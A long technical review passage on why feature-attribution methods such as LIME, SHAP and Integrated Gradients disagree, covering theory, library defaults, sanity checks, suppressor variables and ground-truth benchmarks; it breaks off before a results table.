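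$$\ell_{\text{gm}} = \big\|\nabla_\xi f - \nabla_\xi g\big\|^2 .$$

The last column of this table gives each method's result for the model $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 1$, with 0 as the reference input where the method needs one.

| Method | Neighbourhood | Loss | $x^2$ at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gaussian noise around the input, shrinking to nothing | Gradient matching | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise around the input | Gradient matching | 2 |
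| C-LIME | Gaussian noise around the input | Squared error | 2 |
| Gradient times input | The last stretch of the line from zero to the input | Gradient matching | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | The whole line from zero to the input | Gradient matching | 1 |
| LIME | Random features set to zero, weighted by closeness | Squared error | 1 |
| Kernel SHAP | Random features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Squared error | 1 |
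| Occlusion | One feature at a time set to zero | Squared error | 1 |

C-LIME is a variant of LIME that adds noise to the features instead of switching them off. It uses a different loss from SmoothGrad, but with enough samples the two always give the same result. In this example, only the choice of neighbourhood affects the result. Methods whose neighbourhood stays close to $x = 1$ return 2, and methods whose neighbourhood extends to zero return 1.

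The slope of $x^2$ is $2x$, which is 2 at $x = 1$ and averages 1 between 0 and 1. Under gradient matching, the loss of a proposed slope $w$ is the average of $(2x - w)^2$ over the neighbourhood:

| Proposed slope | Loss at the point $x = 1$ | Loss along the line from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (gradient) | $(2-2)^2 = 0$ | $\int_0^1 (2x-2)^2\,dx = 4/3$ |
| 1 (Integrated Gradients) | $(2-1)^2 = 1$ | $\int_0^1 (2x-1)^2\,dx = 1/3$ |

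Each method is best in its own neighbourhood, since the mean of a set of slopes always has the smallest average squared distance from them. The two results also suit different predictions. If $x$ rises from 1 to 1.1, the output rises by 0.21. The gradient predicts a rise of 0.2, while a slope of 1 predicts 0.1. If $x$ drops from 1 to 0, the output falls by 1, as Integrated Gradients implies, whereas the gradient predicts a fall of 2.

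Han and colleagues generalise this in a *no-free-lunch theorem*. They define the distance between the complex model and a class $\mathcal{G}$ of simple ones as the worst error of the best simple model:

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{x}\, \ell(f, g, x).$$

However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is always another in which its largest loss is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. In the proof, the new neighbourhood is the straight line from $x$ to the input where the explanation is furthest off. The loss at that input is at least $d$, because even the best simple model has a loss of $d$ somewhere. For example, the slope of $x^2$ runs from 0 to 2 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, so any single slope is off by at least 1 somewhere. The gradient taken at 1 is exact there but off by 2 at 0.

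The theorem rules out a method that is best for every neighbourhood, but it is weaker than its name suggests. The new neighbourhood may consist of inputs that no user cares about, and if $f$ is linear, then $d$ is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing.

Han and colleagues also ran an experiment on a neural network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 health and economic features. They altered the features that each method ranked lowest and checked how little the prediction changed. When they set these features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. Which methods did best therefore depended on the choice of test, which is also a problem for evaluation metrics.

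### The model-recovery test

Han and colleagues propose a test for choosing among the eight methods. If the model being explained is linear, the explanation should recover it exactly. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + 2x_2$ at the input (2, 5). The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass because they return the weights, 3 and 2. The other five fail because they multiply each weight by the feature's value and return 6 and 10. The two groups therefore disagree about which feature matters more, even though the model is fully known.

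This also explains the split Krishna and colleagues found between the two methods that return rates and the two that multiply by the input. The split held even for logistic regression, a model that is little more than a weighted sum.

Han and colleagues recommend the three passing methods for continuous features, or versions of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input without the multiplication. For features that are either present or absent, they recommend LIME, Kernel SHAP or occlusion, since gradients have no meaning there. They find that none of the eight methods suits features with several separate values, such as a number of children. For example, if a model returns $\sin(\pi x/2)$ and $x$ is 2, the output is 0 with or without the feature. A method that only switches the feature on and off therefore assigns it zero importance, even though the output at $x = 1$ is 1.

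The sine example shows a failure, but multiplying by the input is not clearly a failure. A lender needs the weights to work out how much a 50-euro raise would help, but needs the values 6 and 10 to write a letter that breaks a score down into points. Every method that produces those values would fail the recovery test. The test is therefore better for sorting methods by what they measure than for ranking them by quality.

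### What the framework leaves out

Several popular methods do not fit the formula. DeepLIFT and LRP can violate implementation invariance, so their results depend on more than the function $f$. Han and colleagues exclude guided backpropagation and DeconvNet, two older ways of drawing heatmaps for image networks, because earlier theoretical work found that their maps are largely independent of the model. They put Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and FullGrad in the same group. Heatmaps that show only the size of each gradient fail because they can never recover a negative weight.

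The table also covers only one way of removing a feature, setting it to zero, while practical versions of SHAP usually fill in values from the data. *GRANITE* (2026) calls this choice masking and treats it as one of two sources of disagreement. The other is how a method handles interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. The loan model has an interaction because it multiplies income by clean years, so occlusion and the Shapley value give its features different credit. Masking can cause disagreement even about a feature that has no interactions and enters the model as a plain weighted term.

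### Wrong answers or different questions?

Krishna and colleagues conclude that practitioners may be relying on misleading explanations. They suggest that as models grow more complex, methods are more likely to produce explanations that are false in different ways. The methods disagreed about as much on the neural networks as on logistic regression, or more. Han and colleagues instead view each of the conflicting explanations as accurate in its own domain.

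Han and colleagues have the stronger argument when attributions are exact. The gradient assigns 0 to the refused applicant's income, correctly showing that a small raise would not help. Occlusion assigns it 8, which is also correct, because the score would fall to zero without any income. Two methods can even give a feature opposite signs and both be correct, because the feature can raise the prediction overall while a small increase from its current value lowers it. Disagreement between two methods therefore does not show that either is wrong.

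Some disagreements involve errors. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes two runs of the same SHAP program on the same model and the same credit applicant. One run had loan duration among its top features, while the other highlighted savings, checking account and credit history. Both runs estimated the same quantity, so at least one was inaccurate.

To choose between two accurate explanations, a user needs a question precise enough to select a neighbourhood, and many users don't have one. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, the most common goals were understanding patterns in data and enhancing trust, each named by 58.8% of respondents, followed by debugging at 52.9%. None of these goals determines whether an explanation should report a rate or an amount.

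Sarpong and Commey take the argument about different questions too far. They state as a principle that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, reference, path and perturbation distribution; otherwise it "reflects the choices, not the model". But with zero as the reference, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value all agree on any linear model. If their exact results differ, the disagreement shows that the model is curved or contains an interaction somewhere between zero and the input. *XALIGN* (2026), a visual tool for comparing explanations, also treats disagreement as a source of insight into the model.

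Agreement between methods does not prove that they are correct. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), a study of software that detects poultry disease from sound, warns that several methods can all give high scores to constant background noise, making it look like a reliable sign of disease. The methods may correctly show that the model uses the noise, but a user who takes their agreement as medical evidence would be misled.

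### Training models so that methods agree

Another response is to change the model. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained neural networks to predict well and, at the same time, to get similar attributions from two methods. Training minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\big[\mu\, s + (1-\mu)\, p\big],$$

where $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, $s$ is the correlation between the two methods' feature rankings and $p$ the correlation between their raw scores. The setting $\lambda$ controls how much agreement counts, and $\mu$ balances the two correlations. (The published formula has a plus sign in place of the minus, which would train the methods to disagree. The results show that this is a misprint.)

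Schwarzschild and colleagues used the gradient and Integrated Gradients as the two methods and tested small networks on three tabular datasets with six or seven features. On Californian housing data, rank agreement between the two methods rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also rose between methods not used in training, for example from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME. On electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and the networks still beat a linear model.

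Training a network so that explanation methods agree might make their explanations meaningless. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this by adding random features with no predictive value. On the electricity data, LIME placed these features in its top five 11.8% of the time for ordinary networks and 9.1% for networks trained for agreement. The worst case was SmoothGrad on bank marketing data, where the share of explanations with a random feature in the top five fell from 43.1% to below 1% with this training. This is good evidence against the simplest kind of failure, but an explanation can leave out useless features and still rank the useful ones badly.

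The training also made the networks closer to linear. A standard technique for keeping a network's weights small had the same effect but barely improved agreement. Based on the recovery test, this may be because the two methods differ even on a perfectly linear model, where the gradient returns the weights and the usual form of Integrated Gradients returns the weights multiplied by the input.

Schwarzschild and colleagues do not claim that agreement makes a model easier to interpret, and they did not test whether people judge the retrained models better. Retraining also can't settle which explanation of the original model to believe, because it replaces that model with another. The new model may make the same decisions for different reasons. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that SHAP can give different attributions for models whose predictions match.

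A lender who buys scores from another company cannot retrain the model. GRANITE leaves the model unchanged and looks for regions of the data where explanations agree. In the loan model, applicants who earn more than 40,000 euros form such a region. Their score is four times their number of clean years, so if the reference applicant is also in this region, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value give the same attributions, with zero for income.

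## Which properties are lost when a method is implemented?

Most of the guarantees described so far apply to exact calculations, such as an average over every ordering of the features or an integral over a continuous line. Code has to stop after a finite number of steps, and it needs a value for every setting that the definition leaves open.

### LIME

LIME alters inputs at random, so its explanations can vary between runs. *Green LIME* (2025) calls this instability the most frequent criticism of the method.

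Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, tested whether LIME gives the same explanation each time it is run on the same prediction. They used a random forest that classifies breast tumours as benign or malignant. They explained the prediction for one tumour 100 times, each time with 1,000 altered inputs, and had LIME list the top five of 30 features. Only three features made the list consistently. They also tested LIME on a neural network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements at 24 points in time, which LIME treats as 600 separate features.

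They scored agreement between runs with the Jaccard index, the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Two top-five lists with four features in common score 4/6, or 0.67. These are the averages over all pairs of 20 runs:

| Length of list | Tumour | First sepsis patient | Second sepsis patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
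| 3 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

For the second sepsis patient, two runs agreed on the single most important feature less than a third of the time.

More samples reduce the noise, but only with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many model runs. Zhou and colleagues propose S-LIME, which draws more samples when needed. Each time LIME selects a feature, S-LIME tests whether that feature's lead over the runner-up could be due to chance, and samples further if so. With up to 100,000 samples per explanation, the lowest score for either sepsis patient rose to 0.78. If two features matter equally, no sample is large enough to separate them, and S-LIME keeps drawing samples until it reaches its limit.

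*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) traces LIME's instability on photographs to the kernel width $\sigma$, which determines how quickly an altered input loses weight with distance. LIME's default for images is 0.25. If the squared distance is the number of missing patches, as the paper assumes, an image with one of its 20 patches missing has a weight of $e^{-16}$, or about $10^{-7}$, and one with ten missing has a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Random switching almost always removes several patches, so nearly every sample has almost no weight. The code also penalises large coefficients, which then shrinks all the coefficients towards zero. In tests on 100 photographs with ten random seeds each, the top-20 lists had a Jaccard index of only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 samples.

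These weights depend heavily on how the code measures distance. With cosine distance, another common choice, the image with ten missing patches would have a weight of about 0.25. A reported kernel width therefore means little unless the distance measure is reported too.

Tan and colleagues propose building the weights into the sampling, so that every sample counts equally, and report stable explanations from 200 to 400 samples. But with a width of 0.25, their published formula removes each patch only about once in nine million draws. Nearly all of a few hundred samples would then be the unaltered photograph, and an explanation fitted to identical images would be stable but contain no information about which patches matter.

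A wider kernel makes LIME more stable, but it also changes what LIME estimates. In the loan model, equal weights give each feature 4 points and a very narrow kernel gives each nearly 8. Extra samples make each estimate more precise but don't remove the difference between them. Han and colleagues add that, as far as they know, LIME implementations never test the linear model on altered inputs that weren't used to fit it, so it can overfit a small sample.

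The default binning of numbers also changes what the result means. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) applies LIME to a random forest that predicts from 12 census features whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. Binning raised the linear model's median $R^2$, a measure of fit for which 1 is perfect, from 0.545 to about 0.62. But a coefficient for age then describes the effect of being in a certain quarter of the age distribution rather than a slope, and the better fit doesn't show which of these a user needs.

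For images, LIME assigns one score to each patch. If the segmentation program puts a dog's ear and the grass behind it in the same patch, LIME can't show which of them the classifier relied on, however many samples it uses.

### SHAP

Exact Shapley values require predictions for all $2^d$ combinations of $d$ features, or about 1.07 billion combinations for 30 features. If the code fills in the unknown features from 100 rows of data, it has to run the model on about 107 billion inputs to explain a single prediction.

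Kernel SHAP samples combinations of features instead of evaluating all of them. By default, the Python library SHAP evaluates $2d + 2048$ combinations, where $d$ is the number of features. This is enough to cover every combination of up to 11 features, but only about 0.2% of the combinations of 20 features.

The noise can still be small. Patel ran Kernel SHAP and LIME repeatedly on the same 120 people from the census data. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for Kernel SHAP and 0.944 for LIME, so LIME was far more stable with these 12 features than on the sepsis data. The comparison favours Kernel SHAP because it ran the model on 60,000 inputs per explanation (1,500 combinations with 40 rows each), while LIME used 5,000.

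Another approach is to sample orders of the features. SHAP's permutation explainer goes through a random order forwards and then backwards. ModelOriented, which publishes similar software for R, says this takes $2d + 1$ evaluations per order. A single order gives exact values if the model has no interactions among three or more features.

With a three-way interaction, averaging over one feature order and its reverse can give wrong Shapley values that still satisfy completeness. Take $f = x_1x_2x_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1), with zeros as the reference. The exact Shapley value is 1/3 for each feature. In the order 1, 2, 3, the product stays at zero until feature 3 is added, so feature 3 gets all the credit. In the reverse order, feature 1 gets it all. The averages are 1/2, 0 and 1/2, which sum to 1 as completeness requires, but feature 2 gets no credit even though it matters as much as the others.

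Patel's Kernel SHAP values matched the required total to within rounding error in all 3,240 explanations, but the code forces them to, so checking the sum doesn't detect sampling error.

The library's defaults can break other axioms. Since version 0.47.0, Kernel SHAP has kept only ten features unless the user changes the setting. If a model adds up 12 features that each contribute 1 point, the exact values are 1 each. The default gives two of them zero and the other ten an average of 1.2. The values still sum to 12, so completeness holds, but features that contribute equally get different values, which violates symmetry. Patel switched this selection off but still describes an older default.

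For decision trees, the library has an algorithm that computes exact values quickly by following the branches. SHAP's tree explainer offers two value functions. The marginal version needs background data from the user, while the path-dependent version works without it. When the tree splits on an unknown feature, the path-dependent version follows both branches and weights each by the number of training examples that took it.

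Suppose a lender's tree asks first whether the applicant has a permanent job, then whether their payment record is clean. It returns 1 for a clean record and 0 otherwise, whatever the answer about the job. Half of the training applicants have a permanent job; 90% of them have a clean record, compared with 10% of the others. An applicant with a permanent job and a clean record gets these values:

| Version | Permanent job | Clean record |
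|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0.5 |
| Path-dependent | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Path-dependent, if the tree asks only about the record | 0 | 0.5 |

The two trees make identical decisions, so the path-dependent version violates implementation invariance. By default, SHAP uses the marginal version if the user supplies background data, which is optional, and the path-dependent version otherwise. Another Python library, shapiq, defaults to the path-dependent version.

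The units of the contributions also depend on a default setting. For a yes/no classifier built with XGBoost, a popular program for training trees, the tree explainer divides up the log-odds by default, so the contributions can't be read as percentage points. A contribution of 2 raises the probability from 50% to 88% if the log-odds start at 0, but only from 88% to 98% if they start at 2.

The marginal version assumes that features are independent, as the documentation of SHAP's sampling explainer states, and using more samples doesn't weaken that assumption. The background data introduces a separate error, because SHAP's standard tool for filling in table columns uses at most 100 rows by default. If incomes have a standard deviation of 20,000 euros, the average of 100 random rows typically misses the true average by about 2,000 euros. In a linear model, this shifts the attribution for income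 by the error times the income coefficient. The R package *kernelshap* defaults to 200 rows and calculates exact values for up to eight features, so it can return different attributions from the Python package SHAP for the same model and data.

### Integrated Gradients

The finite sums that approximate Integrated Gradients can miss the required total by much more than they did for the loan applicant. For the box with volume $f = x_1^2x_2$ at (2, 3), the gradients at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from (0, 0) contribute $24\alpha^2$ for width and $12\alpha^2$ for height. The exact total is

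$$\int_0^1 36\alpha^2\,d\alpha = 12.$$

A right-endpoint sum divides the line into $n$ equal steps and uses the gradient at the end of each one. Its total is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} 36\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{6(n+1)(2n+1)}{n^2}.$$

With four steps, width gets 11.25 and height 5.63, or about 16.9 cubic units for a box that holds 12. Other rules do better:

| Rule | Total with 4 steps | Total with 50 steps |
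|---|---|---|
| Right endpoints | 16.88 | 12.36 |
| Left endpoints | 7.88 | 11.64 |
| Midpoints | 11.81 | 12.00 |
| Trapezoidal (mean of left and right) | 12.38 | 12.00 |
| Gauss–Legendre | 12 | 12 |

The Gauss–Legendre rule spaces its points unevenly and weights them so that $n$ points give the exact integral of any polynomial of degree $2n-1$ or less. Two points would be enough for the box.

Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, written for PyTorch, uses this rule with 50 points by default. Seldon's *integrated gradients* also uses this rule by default, while Xplique's *integrated gradients* uses the trapezoidal rule. The documentation for PyHealth, a library for medical models, describes a Riemann approximation with 50 steps, from the family that includes endpoint sums. None of these libraries computes the coarse four-step sum by default.

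The Gauss–Legendre rule loses much of its advantage when the gradient jumps, as it does in many neural networks. The loan model has such a jump where income reaches its ceiling. For the refused applicant, the rule with four points attributes 1.44 to income and 5.44 to clean years, a total of 6.87 instead of 8. Using four right endpoints gives a closer total, 8.5. With 50 points, both rules miss the total by about 0.1.

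Two toy networks in Captum's guide illustrate this. In the first, the gradient jumps exactly halfway along the line, where the symmetry of the Gauss–Legendre points cancels the error, and the total is off by only about 0.00001. In the second, it jumps a third of the way along, and the total is off by 0.0057 even with 100 points. Both errors are tiny, but the first is not representative.

Captum reports the gap between the sum of the attributions and the required total only if the user asks for it. A small gap doesn't guarantee that each attribution is right, because errors for different features can cancel out.

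The check also doesn't assess the choice of reference. Captum uses zeros if the user supplies no reference. For an income column, zero means no income in raw data, but an average income if the lender has standardised the column so that its average is zero.

### Inputs unlike the data

All three methods can run the model on off-distribution inputs. LIME blanks out parts of an image, SHAP combines one person's features with another's, and Integrated Gradients uses dimmed copies of a photograph. Tan and colleagues found that LIME's altered photographs are typically about 70% as far from the original as an all-black image is. Patel notes that in tabular data, LIME can create people with two occupations or none if each occupation has its own column. Treating those columns as one feature prevents this, but not other impossible combinations, such as a retired teenager.

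Training does little to control what a model does with such inputs, yet its behaviour there can dominate the explanation. Suppose a lender has two income columns, one from the applicant and one from the tax office, and the two always agree. A model could compute

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 100\,(x_1 - x_2).$$

For every real applicant, the model's output equals $x_1$. But if an applicant's income is one unit above average, marginal SHAP assigns 101 to the first column and −100 to the second.

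Integrated Gradients gives the same numbers if the reference is an applicant with average income. Every point on the line from the reference to the input is realistic, because both columns rise together. But the gradient measures the effect of changing one column without the other, which never happens in the data, so staying close to real inputs is not enough to avoid the problem. Conditional SHAP would give each column 0.5.

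Neither answer is simply wrong. Patel cites earlier work that describes this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data. An engineer would want to see 101 and −100, because the model will fail badly if the two sources ever differ. For the applicant, those numbers describe something that has never happened to anyone. People can also manipulate explanations by changing how the model behaves off-distribution, without changing any real decision.

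### Which losses can be repaired?

The losses differ in what it takes to repair them:

| Remedy | LIME | SHAP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computation | Variation between runs | Error from sampling combinations or orders | Numerical error in the integral |
| A documented setting | Kernel width, distance measure, binning, segmentation | Number of features kept, background data, version for trees, units | Reference input, integration rule |
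| None within the method | Errors of a linear fit to a curved model | No single meaning for "unknown feature" | Sensitivity to changes that never occur in the data |

More computation brings the code's output closer to the value the method defines, which may not answer the user's question. Documenting a setting lets readers interpret the numbers and repeat the calculation, but doesn't show that the setting was a good choice.

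Data preparation belongs with these settings, even though it happens outside the explainability library. Patel replaced each person's age with the midpoint of one of three equally wide age ranges and left the random forest unchanged. Only 5.8% of the predicted classes changed, but Kernel SHAP's attribution for age moved by a median of 59 times its normal variation between runs. Part of that change is legitimate, because the model received different ages. The top three features typically stayed the same, so a user who looked only at those would have missed this change.

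Patel recommends rerunning a method on unchanged inputs before attributing a difference to anything else. This mattered for LIME, where in four of six tests with different age ranges, the attribution for age changed no more than it did between two ordinary runs. Reruns are easy to do, but they detect only random error. If the code uses the same 100 background rows or drops the same features every time, each run will repeat the resulting error.

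## Do methods find the right features when the answer is known?

To detect errors that recur in every rerun, researchers need ground truth, a known correct answer about which features matter. They can create it by building the data or the model themselves. An easier check is to deliberately damage a trained model and see whether its explanations change.

### Randomised models

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) broke image classifiers in two ways to see whether the heatmaps would change. In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and drew a new heatmap at each stage. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, because it has learned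 nothing about how images relate to their correct labels. A method whose heatmaps stay the same in these tests can't help anyone debug the model.

The gradient and Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer, both passed the two tests. However, Han and colleagues later grouped Grad-CAM with methods whose maps are largely independent of the model. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. Its maps did change in the label test, but they still highlighted most of the digit and would have looked plausible to a viewer.

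Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. A bird's outline remained visible in their maps after several blocks of the network were randomized, but the rank correlation between the old and new signed attributions fell to zero almost at once. The outline remained because both methods multiply by the input. Suppose an image has four pixels with the values (0, 0, 1, 1), and the network is a plain weighted sum. With trained weights of (2, −1, 3, 1), gradient times input returns (0, 0, 3, 1). With random weights of (−1, 2, −2, 3), it returns (0, 0, −2, 3). The order and one of the signs have changed, but a heatmap of absolute values still highlights the same two pixels.

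Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that these verdicts depend on the task. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and correct heatmaps of both would then highlight the digit. So they designed tasks in which the two networks should respond to different things. In one, they put small photographs of objects from two groups side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation now passed. Its map of the trained network highlighted the espresso, while its map of the random network covered both photographs.

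Their evidence consists of example maps, without the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues used. Guided backpropagation still fails on ordinary photographs, where its maps look the same whether or not the network has learned anything. But the evidence does show that whether a method passes depends on the task as well as the method. Passing is a low bar, since a program that printed new random numbers for every model would pass. Researchers still use randomisation tests, and now run them on sparse autoencoders too.

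### Suppressor variables

A model can become more accurate by using a feature that is unrelated to what it predicts. Suppose one sensor records a signal $s$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, plus some noise $n$. A second sensor records only the noise, and the model has to predict the signal:

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n, \qquad y = s .$$

The best model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2$, which always equals $s$. It gives $x_2$ a weight of −1, although $x_2$ is statistically independent of the target and so cannot predict it on its own. A feature that the model uses to remove noise from another feature, as it uses $x_2$ here, is called a *suppressor variable*.

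Suppose the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, so the readings are 4 and 3. With zeros as the reference input, and noise that averages zero, the methods return these values:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, marginal SHAP | 4 | −3 |
| Conditional SHAP, if the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 3 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
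| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

The two versions of SHAP give $x_2$ opposite signs. Only Pattern, a global method that reports the covariance between each feature and the model's output, gives it zero.

The size of a weight doesn't reliably indicate how informative a feature is either. If the second sensor recorded the noise at half strength, the best model would be $x_1 - 2x_2$, and the uninformative feature would have a weight twice as large in magnitude as the informative one.

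Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) give a medical example in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. The normal level of a disease marker may differ between men and women even if the disease is equally common in both. A model given the patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and diagnose more accurately. A doctor who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

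They generated 100 datasets to measure how often methods lead to this mistake. Each dataset had 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class affected only pixels in the left half of the image. A noise pattern covered both top corners, so a classifier could use the top right corner to remove noise from the top left. They trained linear classifiers and scored each method by how reliably it ranked class-related pixels above unrelated ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

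LIME and two methods that shuffle feature values levelled off at around 0.6, even when the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. SHAP and LRP did moderately well. Pattern, its extensions to neural networks, and the related method FIRM came close to 1. LRP and the shuffling methods gave more importance to the corner with only noise than to the corner with only signal.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the methods' answers exactly for two features whose noise is only partly shared. If the noise has standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and a correlation of $c$, the weights of the best linear model satisfy

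$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2},$$

so the suppressor gets some weight whenever $c$ is not zero. The gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients, partial dependence curves and both versions of SHAP then credit it, and the nearest counterfactual changes it. (The published formula for Integrated Gradients contains squares, which can't be right for a linear model. The correct value is $w_2(x_2 - x'_2)$, which is also not zero unless the input and the reference have the same $x_2$.) Pattern and FIRM give the suppressor exactly zero. So does a version of the Shapley value that divides up the model's $R^2$ instead of its prediction.

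### What does "important" mean?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, blame such results on the lack of any formal definition of a correct explanation. LIME's inventors, they point out, never specified which features it ought to highlight, so the algorithm became its own definition of importance. Axioms rule out some absurd answers without identifying the right one. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to start from what users need to know, turn that into a formal problem, and only then design a method and test it against known answers. As a minimum they propose the *statistical association property*:

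$$x_j \text{ is marked as important} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \text{ is not independent of } y .$$

But the model does use $x_2$. If the second sensor breaks and reads 0 instead of 3, the model's output jumps from 1 to 4. An engineer who trusted Pattern's score of zero and removed the sensor would make the model's output wrong. Pattern would also give a nonzero score to a feature that the model ignores if that feature is correlated with the output.

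Haufe and colleagues question whether "using a feature" has a clear meaning in such cases. The output of $x_1 - x_2$ is always the signal, so it has no statistical relationship with $x_2$. If the noise increases, both readings rise equally and the output doesn't change. The engineer is also right that the output changes when only one reading changes.

The dispute is therefore about what "important" means. In their image study, Wilming and colleagues distinguish features that influence the model from features that are related to the target. Here both readings influence the model, but only $x_1$ is related to the target. An engineer deciding which sensors the model can do without needs to know which features influence the model, while a doctor looking for causes of a disease needs to know which are related to the target.

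Haufe and colleagues are wrong to treat the statistical association property as necessary for diagnosing models, since answering the engineer's question is also a form of diagnosis. Their warning about misreading attributions is more convincing. A hiring model may give sex a large weight because it discriminates, or because it uses sex to remove differences between men and women from another feature, and the attribution looks the same in both cases.

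### Tests with built-in answers

Most recent tests define importance as influence on the model. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small neural networks by hand, so that each network computes a known formula and tests one kind of behaviour. They also trained ordinary networks with three hidden layers of 100 units on data from the same formulas. The table gives the mean squared difference between each method's attributions and the expected ones (0 is perfect), first for the handcrafted network and then for the trained one.

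| Method | One feature cancels another | One feature changes another's weight | A value of zero matters | Logical AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.000 / 0.084 | 0.000 / 0.345 | 0.000 / 0.044 |
| Gradient times input | 0.175 / 0.108 | 0.000 / 0.124 | 11.899 / 0.953 | 0.094 / 0.066 |
| Shapley value, sampled orders | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.000 / 0.218 | 0.010 / 0.045 |
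| Kernel SHAP | 0.470 / 0.574 | 0.128 / 0.131 | 0.000 / 0.301 | 0.355 / 0.187 |
| LIME, no complexity penalty | 0.179 / 0.253 | 0.099 / 0.104 | 0.000 / 0.247 | 0.064 / 0.072 |

Every method did well on plain weighted sums, with errors of at most 0.006, but none was best in all four columns. Gradient times input always assigns zero credit to a feature whose value is zero, so it failed badly when a zero mattered, as a heart rate of zero would.

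Kernel SHAP did much worse than the other Shapley method in three of the columns, although both estimate the same quantity. This is probably because the program used too few combinations of features. Lee and colleagues blame the linear model that Kernel SHAP fits, but fitting that model gives exact Shapley values when enough combinations are used.

The expected answer depends partly on how it is derived. Lee and colleagues derived it by setting features to a reference value, usually zero. When one feature changed another's weight, Integrated Gradients matched the expected answer exactly and the Shapley method was off by 0.073. The Shapley value has its own rule for dividing credit for interactions, so at least part of the 0.073 probably comes from dividing that credit differently.

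The tests also exposed a fault in how Captum, a widely used library, implements DeepLIFT. In one classifier, some features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they can't affect the predicted probabilities and should get no credit. Captum's DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 on this test. It applied a normalising step to the probabilities, but DeepLIFT's inventors intended that step for the scores used to calculate them. When the step was applied to the scores, the error was zero.

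In *Compare-xAI*, Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues collected 22 tests from earlier papers and ran them on more than a dozen methods. They used each method's default settings and ran each test once, because they think most users do the same. In one test, a model returns 80 if a patient has both a cough and a fever, and a method passes if it gives the two symptoms equal credit. In another, a model uses race to make decisions about real defendants but behaves fairly on inputs unlike the real data, and a method passes if it still ranks race as the most important feature.

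These are some of the scores from October 2022, in percent:

| Method | Fidelity | Resistance to attack | Stability | Simplicity | Large inputs | Published overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 89.0 | 0 | 99.7 | 98.5 | 40.9 | 82.0 |
| Kernel SHAP | 100.0 | 11.1 | 85.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 79.3 |
| Random numbers | 12.9 | 50.0 | 30.7 | 0 | 33.3 | 31.7 |

LIME has the highest overall score, but only because the calculation leaves out its score of zero. If that zero is included, LIME's average is 65.6 and Kernel SHAP ranks first. In the attack test, random numbers scored higher than every real method that has a score, because an attacker cannot manipulate explanations that don't depend on the model. No method passed every test, and the median method failed 17.6% of its tests outright.

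Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, use the model's own reactions as the right answer. The true importance of a part $S$ of the input is

$$g_S = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } S) .$$

The first test uses artificial bird silhouettes with removable beaks, wings and other parts. The training data include incomplete birds, so that removing a part doesn't produce an image unlike the training data. A second test uses time series made from the birds' outlines, and a third uses a small network on a table with three features.

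A different method did best on each kind of data. The score here is the overlap between the attributions and the true importances, with 1 as a perfect match:

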